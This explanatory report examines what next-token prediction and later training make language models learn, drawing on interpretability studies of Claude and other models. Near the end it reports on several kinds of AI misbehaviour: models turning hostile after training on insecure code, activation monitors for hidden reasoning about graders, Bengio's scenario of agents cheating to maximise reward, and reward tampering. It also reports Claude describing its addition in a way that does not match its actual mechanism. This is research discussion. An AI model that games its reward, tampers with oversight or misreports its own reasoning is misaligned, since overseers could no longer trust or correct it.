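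Some of the detour failures are not failures of prediction, however. Someone following the shortest route never takes a random wrong turn, so such contexts hardly occur in the training data, and the loss barely constrains what a model does in them. Even a perfect predictor of shortest routes could fail there. Random walks cover far more situations, and the model trained on them handled detours much better. Similarly, the Othello network trained on synthetic games did well on the stricter tests and kept playing almost perfectly after forced detours, while the one trained on championship games did poorly on the tests and failed immediately after detours.

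*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) later tested what a transformer trained on Othello learns when it is trained further on a little new data. The new tasks depended only on the state of the board, so a network that had organised its knowledge around the board should have treated identical boards alike. On this measure, the transformer scored no better than one with no previous training (0.703 against 0.708). A model trained to output the board itself often got some squares wrong but still produced a board with exactly the right legal moves. The network seemed to have kept enough of the board to determine the next move.

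This appears to conflict with Shai and colleagues' finding that a transformer keeps distinctions it doesn't need to predict the next token, but the experiments measured different things. Regression shows what information is present in the network's activity, while further training shows which information the network most readily uses on a new task. A network can hold much information that it doesn't readily use. Results from tiny transformers with a few hidden states may also not carry over to a game with an enormous number of possible boards.

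### Kepler or Newton

Vafa and colleagues also trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the orbits of planets in simulated solar systems. Its predictions were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999. They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet. Under Newton's law, this force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance. The network's predicted forces instead fitted a nonsensical formula, and a different one for each of five samples of solar systems.

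The experiment shows that excellent prediction doesn't guarantee the explanation a physicist would give. It is weaker evidence that the network took a shortcut, because predicting orbits doesn't require computing the force. Johannes Kepler predicted them from ellipses, without a theory of force, and a perfect predictor could do the same. A light planet's path around a heavy star also hardly depends on the planet's own mass, so the positions contain almost no information about that mass, which is one of the quantities in Newton's law.

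*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) identifies part of the reason for the failure. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token, so neighbouring positions began training as unrelated symbols, and the network never learned an accurate map of space. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead, and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up.

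When the network could use a long history of past positions, it learned to fit an ellipse to the orbit and continue the curve, as Kepler did. When it could use only the immediate past, it learned to represent forces, as Newton did. The positions to predict were the same in both cases, so the design of the network determined which method it learned. This is direct evidence that a prediction task does not determine which mechanism a network learns.

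### How close trained models come

Nobody knows the entropy of natural text, so a developer can see that one model has a lower loss than another but not how much of the remaining loss a perfect predictor could remove. The entropy of an artificial source can be known, and putting sequences from such a source in a prompt, as Balcells and colleagues did, lets researchers measure this excess loss in large models too. A more informative test would use long sequences and harder sources, and would check whether the excess loss falls towards zero as models grow or levels off at the excess loss of a rule that uses only the last few tokens.

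A model with low average loss could still fail in rare cases, so the tests should also include pairs of histories that require the same next forecast but different forecasts much later. If a model distinguishes the two histories in a pair, researchers could swap the internal states that differ between them and see whether the later forecasts change to match. If they do, that would show that the model uses the hidden state and doesn't merely contain information about it.

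Yudkowsky's examples suggest another test for abilities that a perfect predictor would need but that average loss barely rewards. Researchers could measure a model's loss on lists of prime factors as the numbers get longer, with the model answering in a single pass. The length at which the loss rises towards that of guessing would show how close training had brought the network to perfect prediction on this task. Repeating the test on other hard but fully determined text, such as long calculations and coded messages, would show whether the loss rises at similar lengths.

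## What has been found inside language models that predict text

Researchers have also looked inside full-size language models, and much of this work comes from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. It is relevant to the slogan "just predicting the next token" because it describes how the models compute their predictions.

### Reading and changing a model's activity

The belief-state experiments used probes, simple formulas that researchers fit to predict something of interest from a network's activations (the numbers its layers produce for each token). A network may not use what a probe finds, so researchers also change some activations while the network runs and check whether the output changes as their hypothesis predicts.

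In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) trained a more readable model to imitate Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The imitation has 30 million components called features. Only a few are active on any one token, and many correspond to something a person can name, such as Texas. For a given prompt, the researchers traced how the imitation's features raised or lowered one another on the way to the output. They treated the resulting diagram as a hypothesis about Claude and tested it by changing the same features in Claude itself.

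For example, Claude completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the diagram, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce the answer. Suppressing the Texas features and switching on features for California changed Claude's answer to "Sacramento", so the state was an intermediate step in the computation. But the diagram also contained a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so Claude was using a shortcut as well.

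### Where to break a line

Source code, old emails and court rulings often have lines of a fixed maximum width. The line break is a token, so a model can lower its loss by predicting where lines break, and even a language model with 70 million parameters learns to do this. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku does it. The model receives text as tokens, without a count of the characters in each token or line. In one prompt the limit was 50 characters, the line so far had 42, and the next word, "aluminum", needed ten with its space and full stop. Claude gave a line break a probability of 79%.

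The training objective doesn't specify how Claude should work out where a line break belongs. To study how it does so, Gurnee and colleagues wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters and averaged Claude's activations at each character position in a line. The 150 averages formed a twisting curve that lay almost entirely within six dimensions. The curve is a compromise between giving each character count its own dimension, which would take 150 dimensions, and placing all the counts on a single straight line, where neighbouring counts would be too close together to tell apart unless the line were extremely long.

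The curve also makes it easy to compare the count with the width. Attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information between tokens, compare two lists of numbers by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results. If the count and the width were single numbers, a larger count would always give a larger result, so nothing would mark the point where the line is nearly full. If each is instead an arrow of length one on a circle, at two degrees per character, a count of 42 points to 84° and a width of 50 to 100°. The result is then the cosine of the angle between the arrows, which is largest when they point the same way. A head that first turns the count by 16°, or eight characters, gets the maximum result of 1 when exactly eight characters remain. With 28 characters left, the arrows are 40° apart and the result is 0.77.

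Similarly, several of Claude's heads turn the six-dimensional curve by different amounts. Several are needed because a single head gives similar results with five characters left and with seventeen, while the sum of the heads' outputs distinguishes the two. Later in the network, the model combines the space remaining with the length of the likely next word, and features that make a line break more likely become active if the word won't fit.

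Gurnee and colleagues tested this account by replacing the six-dimensional part of the activations at the end of the "aluminum" line with the average for a different count. This changed whether Claude broke the line. Erasing the six dimensions greatly increased the loss when the next token was a line break, but had little effect otherwise.

A linear probe also predicted the count almost perfectly (R² of 0.985), although the model doesn't represent the count along a straight line. Someone who relied only on the probe would have read the count accurately but misunderstood the mechanism.

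### Rules of thumb in the counting

The comparison works for any line width, but it relies on a rougher character count. Several attention heads in the first layer each estimate this count by multiplying the number of tokens since the last line break by about four characters per token, and correcting for unusually long or short tokens. Together with heads in the second layer, they produce a good estimate on ordinary prose.

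Unusual input can disrupt this mechanism. In git diffs, which list changes to source code, the string "@@" marks a place where it can make sense to restart the count. Gurnee and colleagues inserted "@@" into the "aluminum" prompt, which has nothing to do with code, without changing the length of the line. Heads that normally attend to the previous line break now also attended to "@@", which disrupted the prediction. A rule that suits one kind of training text had carried over to text where it doesn't apply. When they tried 180 two-character strings in the same place, most had a moderate effect, and the few that disrupted the prediction most were mainly code symbols such as ">>" and "}}".

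The curves do not appear in every task that involves an ordered quantity. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar looked for them in three smaller models, using bracket depth, indentation, table position and number size. They found similar curves when a model could work out the quantity directly from the tokens. When it had to combine information from several positions or extract the quantity from the meaning of the text, the representations had more dimensions or no coherent shape.

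### Choosing a rhyme in advance

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected the model, which writes one word at a time, to choose a rhyme only when it reached the end of the line.

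When researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, Claude wrote a line ending in "habit" instead, and the words leading up to it changed too. They also switched on a "green" feature from another poem at the line break. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", Claude had originally written "Illuminating the peaceful night", but now it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". Across 25 randomly chosen poems, switching on "rabbit" or "green" made the line end in that word 70% of the time.

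These changes justify saying that the model plans, in the sense that it represents possible endings in advance and altering them changes the words that come before the ending. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because their method missed some or because Claude does not always plan.

Pretraining can produce planning even though the model can't change the text it is predicting. People who write couplets choose their words to reach a rhyme, so a model that guesses the rhyme early can better predict the words leading up to it.

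Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) developed a way to read and edit such a plan in English. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, they trained one copy of a model to describe activations in words and another to reconstruct the activations from the description alone. They tried the carrot couplet on the newer Claude Opus 4.6, and the description at the line break repeatedly mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", converted the original and edited descriptions back into activations, and added the difference to Claude's activations at the line break. When they added it strongly enough, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, although neither rhymes with "grab it".

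The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were strange, such as one ending "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". The descriptions also contain made-up details. The one for this couplet quoted a heading, "Foolish poetry!", that was not in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for recurring themes in the descriptions and do not rely on the details.

### Models that have the rhyme but don't use it

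In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) note that the original study of Claude was qualitative, and they developed simpler tests that they could run on many models. They report that adding a suitable pattern to the activations changed the rhyme, or the answer to a question, across these models. This doesn't show where a model stores the rhyme while it writes.

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) looked for where three families of openly available models hold information about an upcoming rhyme. They trained probes to predict the rhyming word from the activations at each position. In the largest model of each family, a probe at the line break did much better than one on the words that followed, so all three models had information about the rhyme at the line break.

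Ma and Rui then tested whether the models used it. In one pair of prompts, the first line ended with "fright" in one and "fear" in the other. While a model ran on the "fright" prompt, they overwrote its activations at a single token with those from the "fear" prompt and checked whether the second line now rhymed with "fear". The table shows how often the rhyme switched when they overwrote the activations in all layers at that token, over 100 completions from five such pairs.

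| Model | Overwriting the last word of the line | Overwriting the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma-3-27B relied on the information at the line break. Ma and Rui traced this to five attention heads, about halfway through the network, that copy the rhyme from the line's last word. The other models had the same information at the line break but used the last word instead. With probes alone, the researchers would have credited all the largest models with a mechanism that only one of them has.

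The experiment was small and tested the sound of the rhyme, so it doesn't show whether Gemma-3-27B had already chosen a word, or whether the other models choose one somewhere else. Developers pretrained all of these models to predict the next token, and all of them can write couplets, but they handle the rhyme differently. We can't tell why from this comparison, because the models also differ in size, data and later training.

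### Adding by two routes

Lindsey and colleagues also examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One group of features estimates the sum by adding roughly 36 and roughly 60 to get about 92. In parallel, another group works out that the last digit is 5, because one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. This step resembles the table of single-digit sums that children memorise. Later features combine the two results into 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

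When the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it said that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. That is how people are taught to add, but the diagram for this conversation showed the same parallel routes as before. Claude learned to describe addition from text that people wrote, but it learned to add through separate adjustments to its weights, so its description is poor evidence of how it adds. Scott Alexander similarly writes on Astral Codex Ten that nobody could have discovered the counting curves by asking Claude.

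The feature for 6 plus 9 was also active in texts that contain no explicit sum. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helped predict the year. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 plus 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. Only the last digit changed, as expected if a separate route supplies it.

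Claude uses the same component for different sums in very different texts, so it isn't just recalling memorised answers. But its method is less general than the one taught in school, which works for numbers of any length. A rough size and a last digit are enough to identify a two-digit sum, but they would leave the middle digits of a ten-digit sum undetermined. The experiments don't show what Claude does with sums that long.

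### How much the methods explain

Lindsey and colleagues say that their diagrams gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases are the successes. Even in these cases, the diagrams captured only a small part of what the model was doing. They treat each attention head's pattern of attention as fixed, so they miss any step that works by redirecting attention. The line-break study does not cover how Claude estimates the width when earlier lines differ in length, or what it does when several next words are plausible.

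Interventions can also mislead, because they may put the network in a state it would never reach by itself. Lindsey and colleagues, for example, usually suppressed a feature by pushing it well below zero. Ma and Rui likewise caution that, in their own experiment, the rhyme at the line break might affect the output only when someone inserts it artificially. The case for planning in Claude is stronger because Lindsey and colleagues both suppressed and added words, and the rest of the line changed to fit.

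In Anthropic's three cases, Claude could have achieved the same loss on those tokens by counting characters exactly, improvising its rhymes or carrying the 1, so researchers had to look inside the model to find out which method it used. Their findings don't imply that every ability of a model comes from a general algorithm. Gurnee and colleagues recommend studying tasks that models do consistently well because the mechanisms are likely to be cleaner, so the best-understood cases are probably tidier than most. Even in the character-counting case, the comparison works for any line width but depends on a count that a stray "@@" can disrupt.

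Anthropic's team has since moved away from trying to explain models completely. Lindsey (2026), *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December, gives several reasons, including that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult to produce. Another is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so developers need ways to detect misbehaviour from activations, including unspoken reasoning about a grader. The team has also found it easier to translate activations into text than to explain whole mechanisms. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such translation tools, though the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a main safeguard. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a year before Anthropic's update.

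## Whether next-token prediction is still the objective after later training

Nearly every chatbot that the public uses has had further training after pretraining, as Claude 3.5 Haiku had when Anthropic's researchers studied its internals. Developers usually fine-tune a pretrained model on example answers. They then apply reinforcement learning, first with people's preferences as the reward and later, or alongside, with outcomes that a program can check. People who reject the slogan "just predicting the next token" often point to these stages, and its defenders reply that the stages change little.

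### What each stage compares the output with

In pretraining, the loss on a document is

−Σ log q(actual next token | all earlier tokens),

where q is the probability that the model gives and the sum runs over the tokens of the document. The document supplies the right answer at every step.

To fine-tune on example answers, which is also called instruction tuning, developers collect requests together with good responses. They use the same loss, but only on the response:

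−Σ log q(next token of the example response | the request and the response so far).

This is still next-token prediction in the full sense, because the model has to predict an existing text. The text now comes from a much smaller collection that the developers chose. On the internet, a question may be followed by another question or a change of subject, but in this collection it is always followed by a helpful answer.

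Reinforcement learning from human feedback takes two steps. People compare pairs of responses, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict which one they will prefer. The reward model gives each response a score r, and by the usual formula

P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)),

so a response that scores one point higher should win about 73% of comparisons. In some versions another AI model makes the comparisons. The language model then writes whole responses of its own, and a policy-gradient update makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Its objective is to maximise

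the average of r(response), over responses that the model itself writes.

The reward model is a predictor because its training compares its output with choices people made. But nothing compares the language model's tokens with a correct next token.

In the last kind of training, a checking program replaces the reward model. The objective is the average of R(response), where R is 1 if the final answer is right or the code passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. For a maths problem, the program compares only the end of the response with the correct answer. The model may write thousands of tokens of reasoning first, and there is no target text for them to match. An unusual method that gives the right answer earns the same reward as a textbook solution.

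### A question that people usually get wrong

Suppose that in the pretraining text, a question is followed by a wrong answer 60% of the time and the right one 40% of the time, and that each answer is a single token. The best predictor gives the two answers those probabilities, and its average loss is 0.97 bits. If a checker then gives a reward of 1 for the right answer and 0 for the wrong one, this predictor's average reward is 0.40.

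Reinforcement then trains the model to give the right answer 95% of the time, which raises its average reward to 0.95. But it now predicts the original text much worse, with a loss of 0.6 × log₂(1/0.05) + 0.4 × log₂(1/0.95), or about 2.6 bits. The two objectives conflict on this question, because any change that raises the reward above 0.40 also raises the loss. A model that always gave the right answer would get the highest possible reward and have an infinite loss.

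Fine-tuning on correct example answers would also raise the loss on the original text, even as the model got better at predicting the examples. The description "predicts the next token" is therefore incomplete without a statement of which text the token comes from.

Developers commonly limit how far reinforcement can move a model. They subtract a penalty for departing from the model they started with, so that the objective becomes

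average r(response) − β × average log(q(response) / p(response)),

where p is the starting model's probability for the response and β sets the weight of the penalty. One reason is that a reward model is reliable only on responses like those people compared, and a language model under no restraint can drift into strange text that happens to score well. The best possible model under this objective takes each response's starting probability, multiplies it by e^(r/β), and rescales the results to add up to one.

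In the example, a penalty weight of 1 would raise the model's accuracy from 40% to only 64%. A weight of 0.3 would raise it to 95%, and a weight of 0.1 to more than 99.99%. So how much later training changes the model depends partly on the penalty weight, which developers choose.

The penalty also gives defenders of the slogan a decent argument. Maximising the penalised reward is mathematically equivalent to matching the reweighted probabilities as closely as possible. One could therefore describe the 95% model as predicting text from an imaginary internet where the ratio of right to wrong answers to this question is 28 times what it really is. But no such text exists. As the penalty shrinks, the target also narrows to the highest-scoring responses, until there is no spread of probabilities left to predict.

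### What a base model does with a question

Kelsey Piper, who wrote the column in The Argument about misleading claims, demonstrated the difference between a base model and a chatbot. Piper installed the base version of GPT-2, a small language model that OpenAI released in 2019, on a laptop and typed "who was the president in 1880". GPT-2 continued, "and the first president ever to resign under fire", followed by more invented text. When Piper added an instruction to answer in iambic pentameter, GPT-2 made up a history involving a Mrs. Taylor. A chatbot given the same request wrote verse about Rutherford B. Hayes, who was president in 1880.

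Piper concludes that almost all the intelligent behaviour we see from AI comes from the work done after pretraining. The GPT-2 demonstration can't support a conclusion that strong, because GPT-2 differs from a current chatbot in size and data as well as in later training, and Piper admits that it is a very weak predictor.

A capable base model can answer questions if the prompt makes an answer the likely continuation. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes how developers format the input as a dialogue between a user and an assistant and let the model continue it. In 2021, Askell and colleagues placed fourteen sample conversations before the user's request, and the assistant was helpful in all of them. The most likely continuation was therefore another helpful reply. Piper's GPT-2 had no such evidence about what kind of document it was continuing.

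Piper also proposes a replacement slogan, that chatbots are machines for interpreting text and finding the response their creators will most approve of. This describes the training more accurately than "next-token predictor" does, but using it to describe the machine still means inferring the mechanism from the training objective.

### How much of the ability comes later

One of Piper's readers replied that fine-tuning only shifts the distribution of predictions, and that almost all the information in a language model is already in the base model. OpenAI's chief scientist similarly writes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the other methods of modern AI are mostly "harnessing" the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large amount of data (Pachocki 2026).

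Later training changes the predictor itself. Lin points out that instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback alter the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, so nobody can detach that training like a filter. Pachocki's claim is about where the ability comes from, which is a separate question and harder to settle.

Pachocki also published the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models back to GPT-3.5, measured on text from the company's own codebase. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Before these figures were published, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* had described a massive shift towards reinforcement learning, with little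 progress in scaling pretraining after GPT-4. That shift happened, but progress in pretraining has also sped up again.

A model's pretraining loss does not measure all of its abilities. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the loss does not depend at all on reinforcement learning, which teaches a model to solve science problems, write code and behave as an assistant. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports the figures Kaplan used in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same pretraining loss, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's composite measure of ability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149.

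According to the semiconductor and AI newsletter SemiAnalysis, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the base model of GPT-4o. If so, the first pair is close to a controlled comparison of two courses of later training on one base, and the whole 15.5-point difference came after pretraining. This counts against the view that later training is a minor adjustment. The comparison doesn't show how well o1 would have done on a worse base.

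Developers have also increased the amount of compute they use for later training. Cursor built its coding model Composer 2.5 on Moonshot AI's openly available Kimi K2.5, and according to Handy AI's *Model Drop* (2026), 85% of the total compute went into Cursor's own training. That 85% is probably not all reinforcement learning, because Cursor pretrained Composer 2, which used the same base, further on code before reinforcement learning. For the earlier Composer 1.5, the agency blog Digital Applied reports that later training used more compute than the base model's pretraining.

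Such shares also depend on whether one counts operations or chip time. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Epoch AI assumes that pretraining runs chips at 15% to 35% of their peak speed and reinforcement learning at 5% to 20%. At the midpoints, reinforcement learning needs twice the chip time for the same number of operations, so if each used half the operations, reinforcement learning would take two-thirds of the chip time. Compute is also a poor measure of how much a model learns. A pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit of information per attempt, even if the attempt runs to thousands of tokens, while pretraining corrects the model at every token.

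Many developers believe that later training mostly draws out abilities the base model already has. For example, a base model has read both good and bad code, and often writes bad code because it is the more likely continuation. Marks and colleagues find the evidence mixed. Guo and colleagues found that language models struggled to learn new encryption schemes that were uncommon in their pretraining data, which fits this view. But when Donoway and colleagues fine-tuned small pretrained models on difficult chess puzzles, the models seemed to acquire the ability from scratch.

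### Predicting a chess move and choosing one

Garrin McGoldrick, quoted by the education technologist Stephen Downes, compares two chess programs. One predicts the move a grandmaster would most likely play. The other chooses the move most likely to win, and learns partly from games it generated through its own exploration. Both output a next move, but McGoldrick thinks it would be strange to call the second a next-move predictor. Boris the Brave similarly argues that after reinforcement learning, language models still write one token at a time but are not, in any meaningful sense, trying to predict any specific token.

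The two programs can produce very different results. Suppose that in some position 5% of grandmasters play a sacrifice that wins 90% of the time, and the rest play ordinary moves that win half the time. The predictor gives the sacrifice a probability of 5%, and the chooser always plays it.

A model asked to predict only the moves of players who went on to win would still usually predict an ordinary move, because most winners in this position played one. By Bayes' rule, it would give the sacrifice a probability of 0.05 × 0.9 / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.5), or about 9%. Reinforcement learning in effect repeats this kind of reweighting on the model's own output. Ten rounds would raise that probability to about 95%, although no group of players in the records ever chose the sacrifice that often.

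The chooser may well predict internally that the sacrifice will win, but choosing a move is still different from predicting it. A doctor who prescribes a drug also relies on a forecast, and we don't say that the doctor predicted the prescription. A chosen move can be bad, but it can't be wrong in the way a predicted move is when the grandmaster plays a different one.

Grzankowski and colleagues, who compared language models to Play-Doh, think such a change of objective gives the model a new function. Pachocki thinks most of the ability comes from pretraining, and McGoldrick argues that "prediction" is now the wrong word for the model's output. A person could accept all three claims, since the first concerns the system's function, the second the source of its abilities and the third the meaning of a word.

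### Selecting a character

Marks and colleagues also describe a view, the persona selection model, on which later training leaves the model a predictor but changes whom it predicts. To predict stories, speeches and forum arguments, a base model has to model the people in them. They gave the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5 the start of a story in which Linda wants a reference from her ex-colleague David, who secretly wants the same job. In the model's continuation, David weighs friendship against ambition and writes a lukewarm reference. On this view, later training selects and refines one such character, called the Assistant, and the model continues to predict what that character would write.

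In its strictest form, the view treats fine-tuning as Bayesian updating, with each training example as evidence about who is speaking. Suppose that in the example above a third of the answers come from careful writers, who are right 95% of the time, and the rest from careless writers, who are right 12.5% of the time. Together they are right 40% of the time, as before. Each right answer in training multiplies the odds that the Assistant is a careful writer by 7.6. After three right answers, the odds have gone from 2 to 1 against to about 219 to 1 in favour, and the model is right almost 95% of the time without having learned anything new about the question.

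| Chance that the model gives the right answer | Loss on all the text, in bits | Loss on careful writers only, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.97 | 1.29 |
| 95% | 2.62 | 0.29 |
| 99.9% | 5.98 | 0.50 |

The 95% model predicts the whole text badly but predicts careful writers perfectly. If reinforcement continues to 99.9%, the model becomes a worse predictor of careful writers too, since none of them is that reliable. Selecting a writer, as the strict view proposes, can't explain that reliability, so something else must be responsible.

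The best evidence for the persona view is that the effects of narrow training spread. Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code in response to ordinary programming requests, and the models began to express wishes to harm people. The main link between insecure code and such wishes is that a person who secretly plants security holes is more likely to have them. The broad change did not appear when models were trained on the same code but the requests openly asked for it to be insecure. Someone who writes insecure code on request is only following instructions. A theory based only on the code would predict the same result in both cases.

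Training can change the Assistant's behavior without including the Assistant's own words. Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many paraphrases of a statement that an AI assistant named Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German, though it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers fine-tuned models only on third-person stories about human characters, and the Assistant took on traits of the characters it resembled.

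Comparisons with base models also support this. *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) infers that a pretrained model should already contain all the "ingredients" of the finished Assistant. Lu and colleagues found a direction in models' activations that corresponds to being an assistant, and the same direction in the base versions, where it seems to represent helpful, professional people. The experiments in *Whether, Not Which* (2026) detected emotional content equally well in the activations of base and instruction-tuned models, though later training had rearranged how the models represent it.

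These comparisons may make the persona view look stronger than it is. Marks and colleagues warn that researchers may find structures left over from pretraining easier to interpret than new ones, and so miss the new ones. They also think that treating fine-tuning as nothing but updating is somewhat too strong for the evidence. Reinforcement learning can produce a skilled agent with no characters to draw on, as when randomly initialised networks learned superhuman chess and Go from self-play. They are unsure whether the persona view will remain as useful if developers scale up later training. More later training gives a network more chances to learn goals that belong to no character, but they did not notice the view becoming a worse guide in 2025, when developers scaled it up a lot.

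### Coin flips that come out well

Reinforcement learning should also damage calibration, the match between a model's probabilities and how often things happen. Suppose a model has grounds for 60% confidence in one answer and 40% in another. Prediction loss is lowest when the model assigns those probabilities. But if the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, a model that samples 60/40 averages 0.52, while one that always gives the first answer averages 0.60. Training therefore pushes the first answer's probability towards 100%. This is one reason the hallucination proof by Kalai and colleagues, which relies on good calibration, covers only base models.

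Marks and colleagues found a stranger distortion in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They wrote a user message saying that a coin flip would decide Claude's task. Heads meant a probability problem about dice, which Claude likes, and tails meant a script for poisoning a city's water supply, which it dislikes. They stopped the message just before the result and had the model continue the user's words. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 versions, with different tasks and with heads and tails swapped, the finished model consistently favoured the outcome Claude would prefer, while its base model typically gave each side about 50%.

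Giving odds of 88 to 1 on a fair coin leads to an expected loss of about 3.2 bits per flip, compared with 1 bit for a 50/50 forecast. No one had trained the model to predict coins this way. Later training adjusts the Assistant's replies, and the words being predicted here were the user's.

In other settings a finished model still behaves like a base model. When Claude Opus 4.6 received "Please write me a poem about cats" without the formatting that marks a conversation, it continued with the closing lines of a data file in which such a sentence might plausibly appear, instead of writing a poem. So the coin result doesn't reflect a general loss of the ability to predict. But even outside a conversation, Sonnet 4.5 refuses to continue a numbered list of instructions for making anthrax, which an ordinary predictor would continue.

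The coin result could mean that later training has given the network preferences that bias its forecasts. It could also be an unusual kind of prediction, if the network has learned that conversations with Claude tend to go on to tasks that Claude accepts. An experimenter could tell these apart by giving the assistant in the transcript a different name and the opposite tastes. If the coin then favoured that character's preferred task, the network would be predicting how a story about the character goes, but if it still favoured Claude's, the network would have the bias whichever character was speaking.

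## The view that agents trained on reward will want reward

Reinforcement learning is also the source of the slogan "it wants reward", which people defend with three different arguments. Some derive it from the definition of reinforcement learning. Others point to programs designed to search for high reward every time they act. Still others argue that a capable enough agent will learn how its reward comes about and act on that knowledge.

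### The argument from the definition

Textbooks define reinforcement learning by the problem of finding a way of acting that collects as much reward as possible. In the Hear This Idea podcast interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen, then a doctoral student at Oxford, describes a program that learns how its actions lead to reward and picks actions to maximise that reward. Many researchers also accept the reward hypothesis, the idea that having any goal can be understood as trying to maximise a reward signal. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) count it among the field's dogmas in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*.

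These definitions make it easy to conclude that a trained agent seeks reward. Cohen and the AI theorist Marcus Hutter open an article on The Decoder, which presents their research to general readers, by explaining that reinforcement learning lets software "figure out how to maximise the reward". In *How Rogue AIs may Arise* (2023), Yoshua Bengio cites reinforcement learning as proof that we can already train goal-directed systems, then considers "AI systems that realize they can cheat to maximize their reward". Once a system has cheated, Bengio writes, its "dominant goal may be to do anything to continue receiving the positive reward", and rules against harming people may matter little by comparison. Bengio compares such a system to a company that lobbies for laws that raise its profits.

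Bengio's text contains no argument that a system trained on reward would try to maximise reward. Its comparison with companies makes this gap easy to miss. Managers read the accounts and know that profit is the aim, but a policy trained by the policy-gradient rule may never receive its reward as an input.

The definition does support a claim about perfect agents. If a policy collects as much reward as possible in every situation, including those where it could seize control of the reward, then it will seize control, whatever its internal workings. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) applies similar reasoning to a "learning system designed to maximize reward", and says there is no principled reason why it could not find the same exploits that people can. This reasoning is useful for finding weaknesses in a reward scheme, but using it to predict a trained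 agent's behavior requires assuming that training produces a policy that is optimal even in situations unlike those in training.

An example from the writer Gwern Branwen shows how an agent trained on reward can fail to want it. A simple network with no inputs chooses between two levers, and only the left one gives reward. Policy-gradient training continues until the network always pulls left, and then the developers stop training and swap the levers. The network keeps pulling left and gets no reward. Its training fitted the textbook definition, but it learned only to pull left. Someone who says that the network wants reward because its training maximised reward has inferred the goal from the objective.

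The reward hypothesis is only that any goal amounts to maximising *some* reward signal, so it doesn't show that agents trained on reward will want the reward they were trained on. Turner's agent that heads for red objects maximises a signal that rewards reaching red objects, even if the developers rewarded it for reaching the goal square.

### Programs that search for reward when they act

The argument from design is much stronger for the systems it covers. AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, looks ahead before each move. It simulates continuations, uses a neural network to estimate how good the resulting positions are, and keeps an average of these values for each candidate move. It mostly explores moves with a high average, but gives a bonus to moves it has seldom tried. A win counts as 1 and a loss as −1.

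Suppose the program considers taking the opponent's queen, and the network values the resulting position at 0.5. The next nine simulations all find that the opponent then wins, and each returns −1. The average falls to (0.5 − 9) / 10 = −0.85, so the program plays something else. Branwen argues that with enough search, the program chooses by the true result despite mistakes in the network's estimates. When they are ahead, such programs give up pieces or territory to make the win safer, because the margin doesn't count. Captured pieces and victory usually go together, but when the program has to choose between them it picks victory, which is strong evidence of a goal in the sense used in this report.

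A language model can also be part of such a system. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes several responses, a reward model scores them, and a program returns the one with the highest score. The whole system searches for a high score, though the network that writes the responses may represent nothing about scoring. A chatbot that samples only one response doesn't perform this search.

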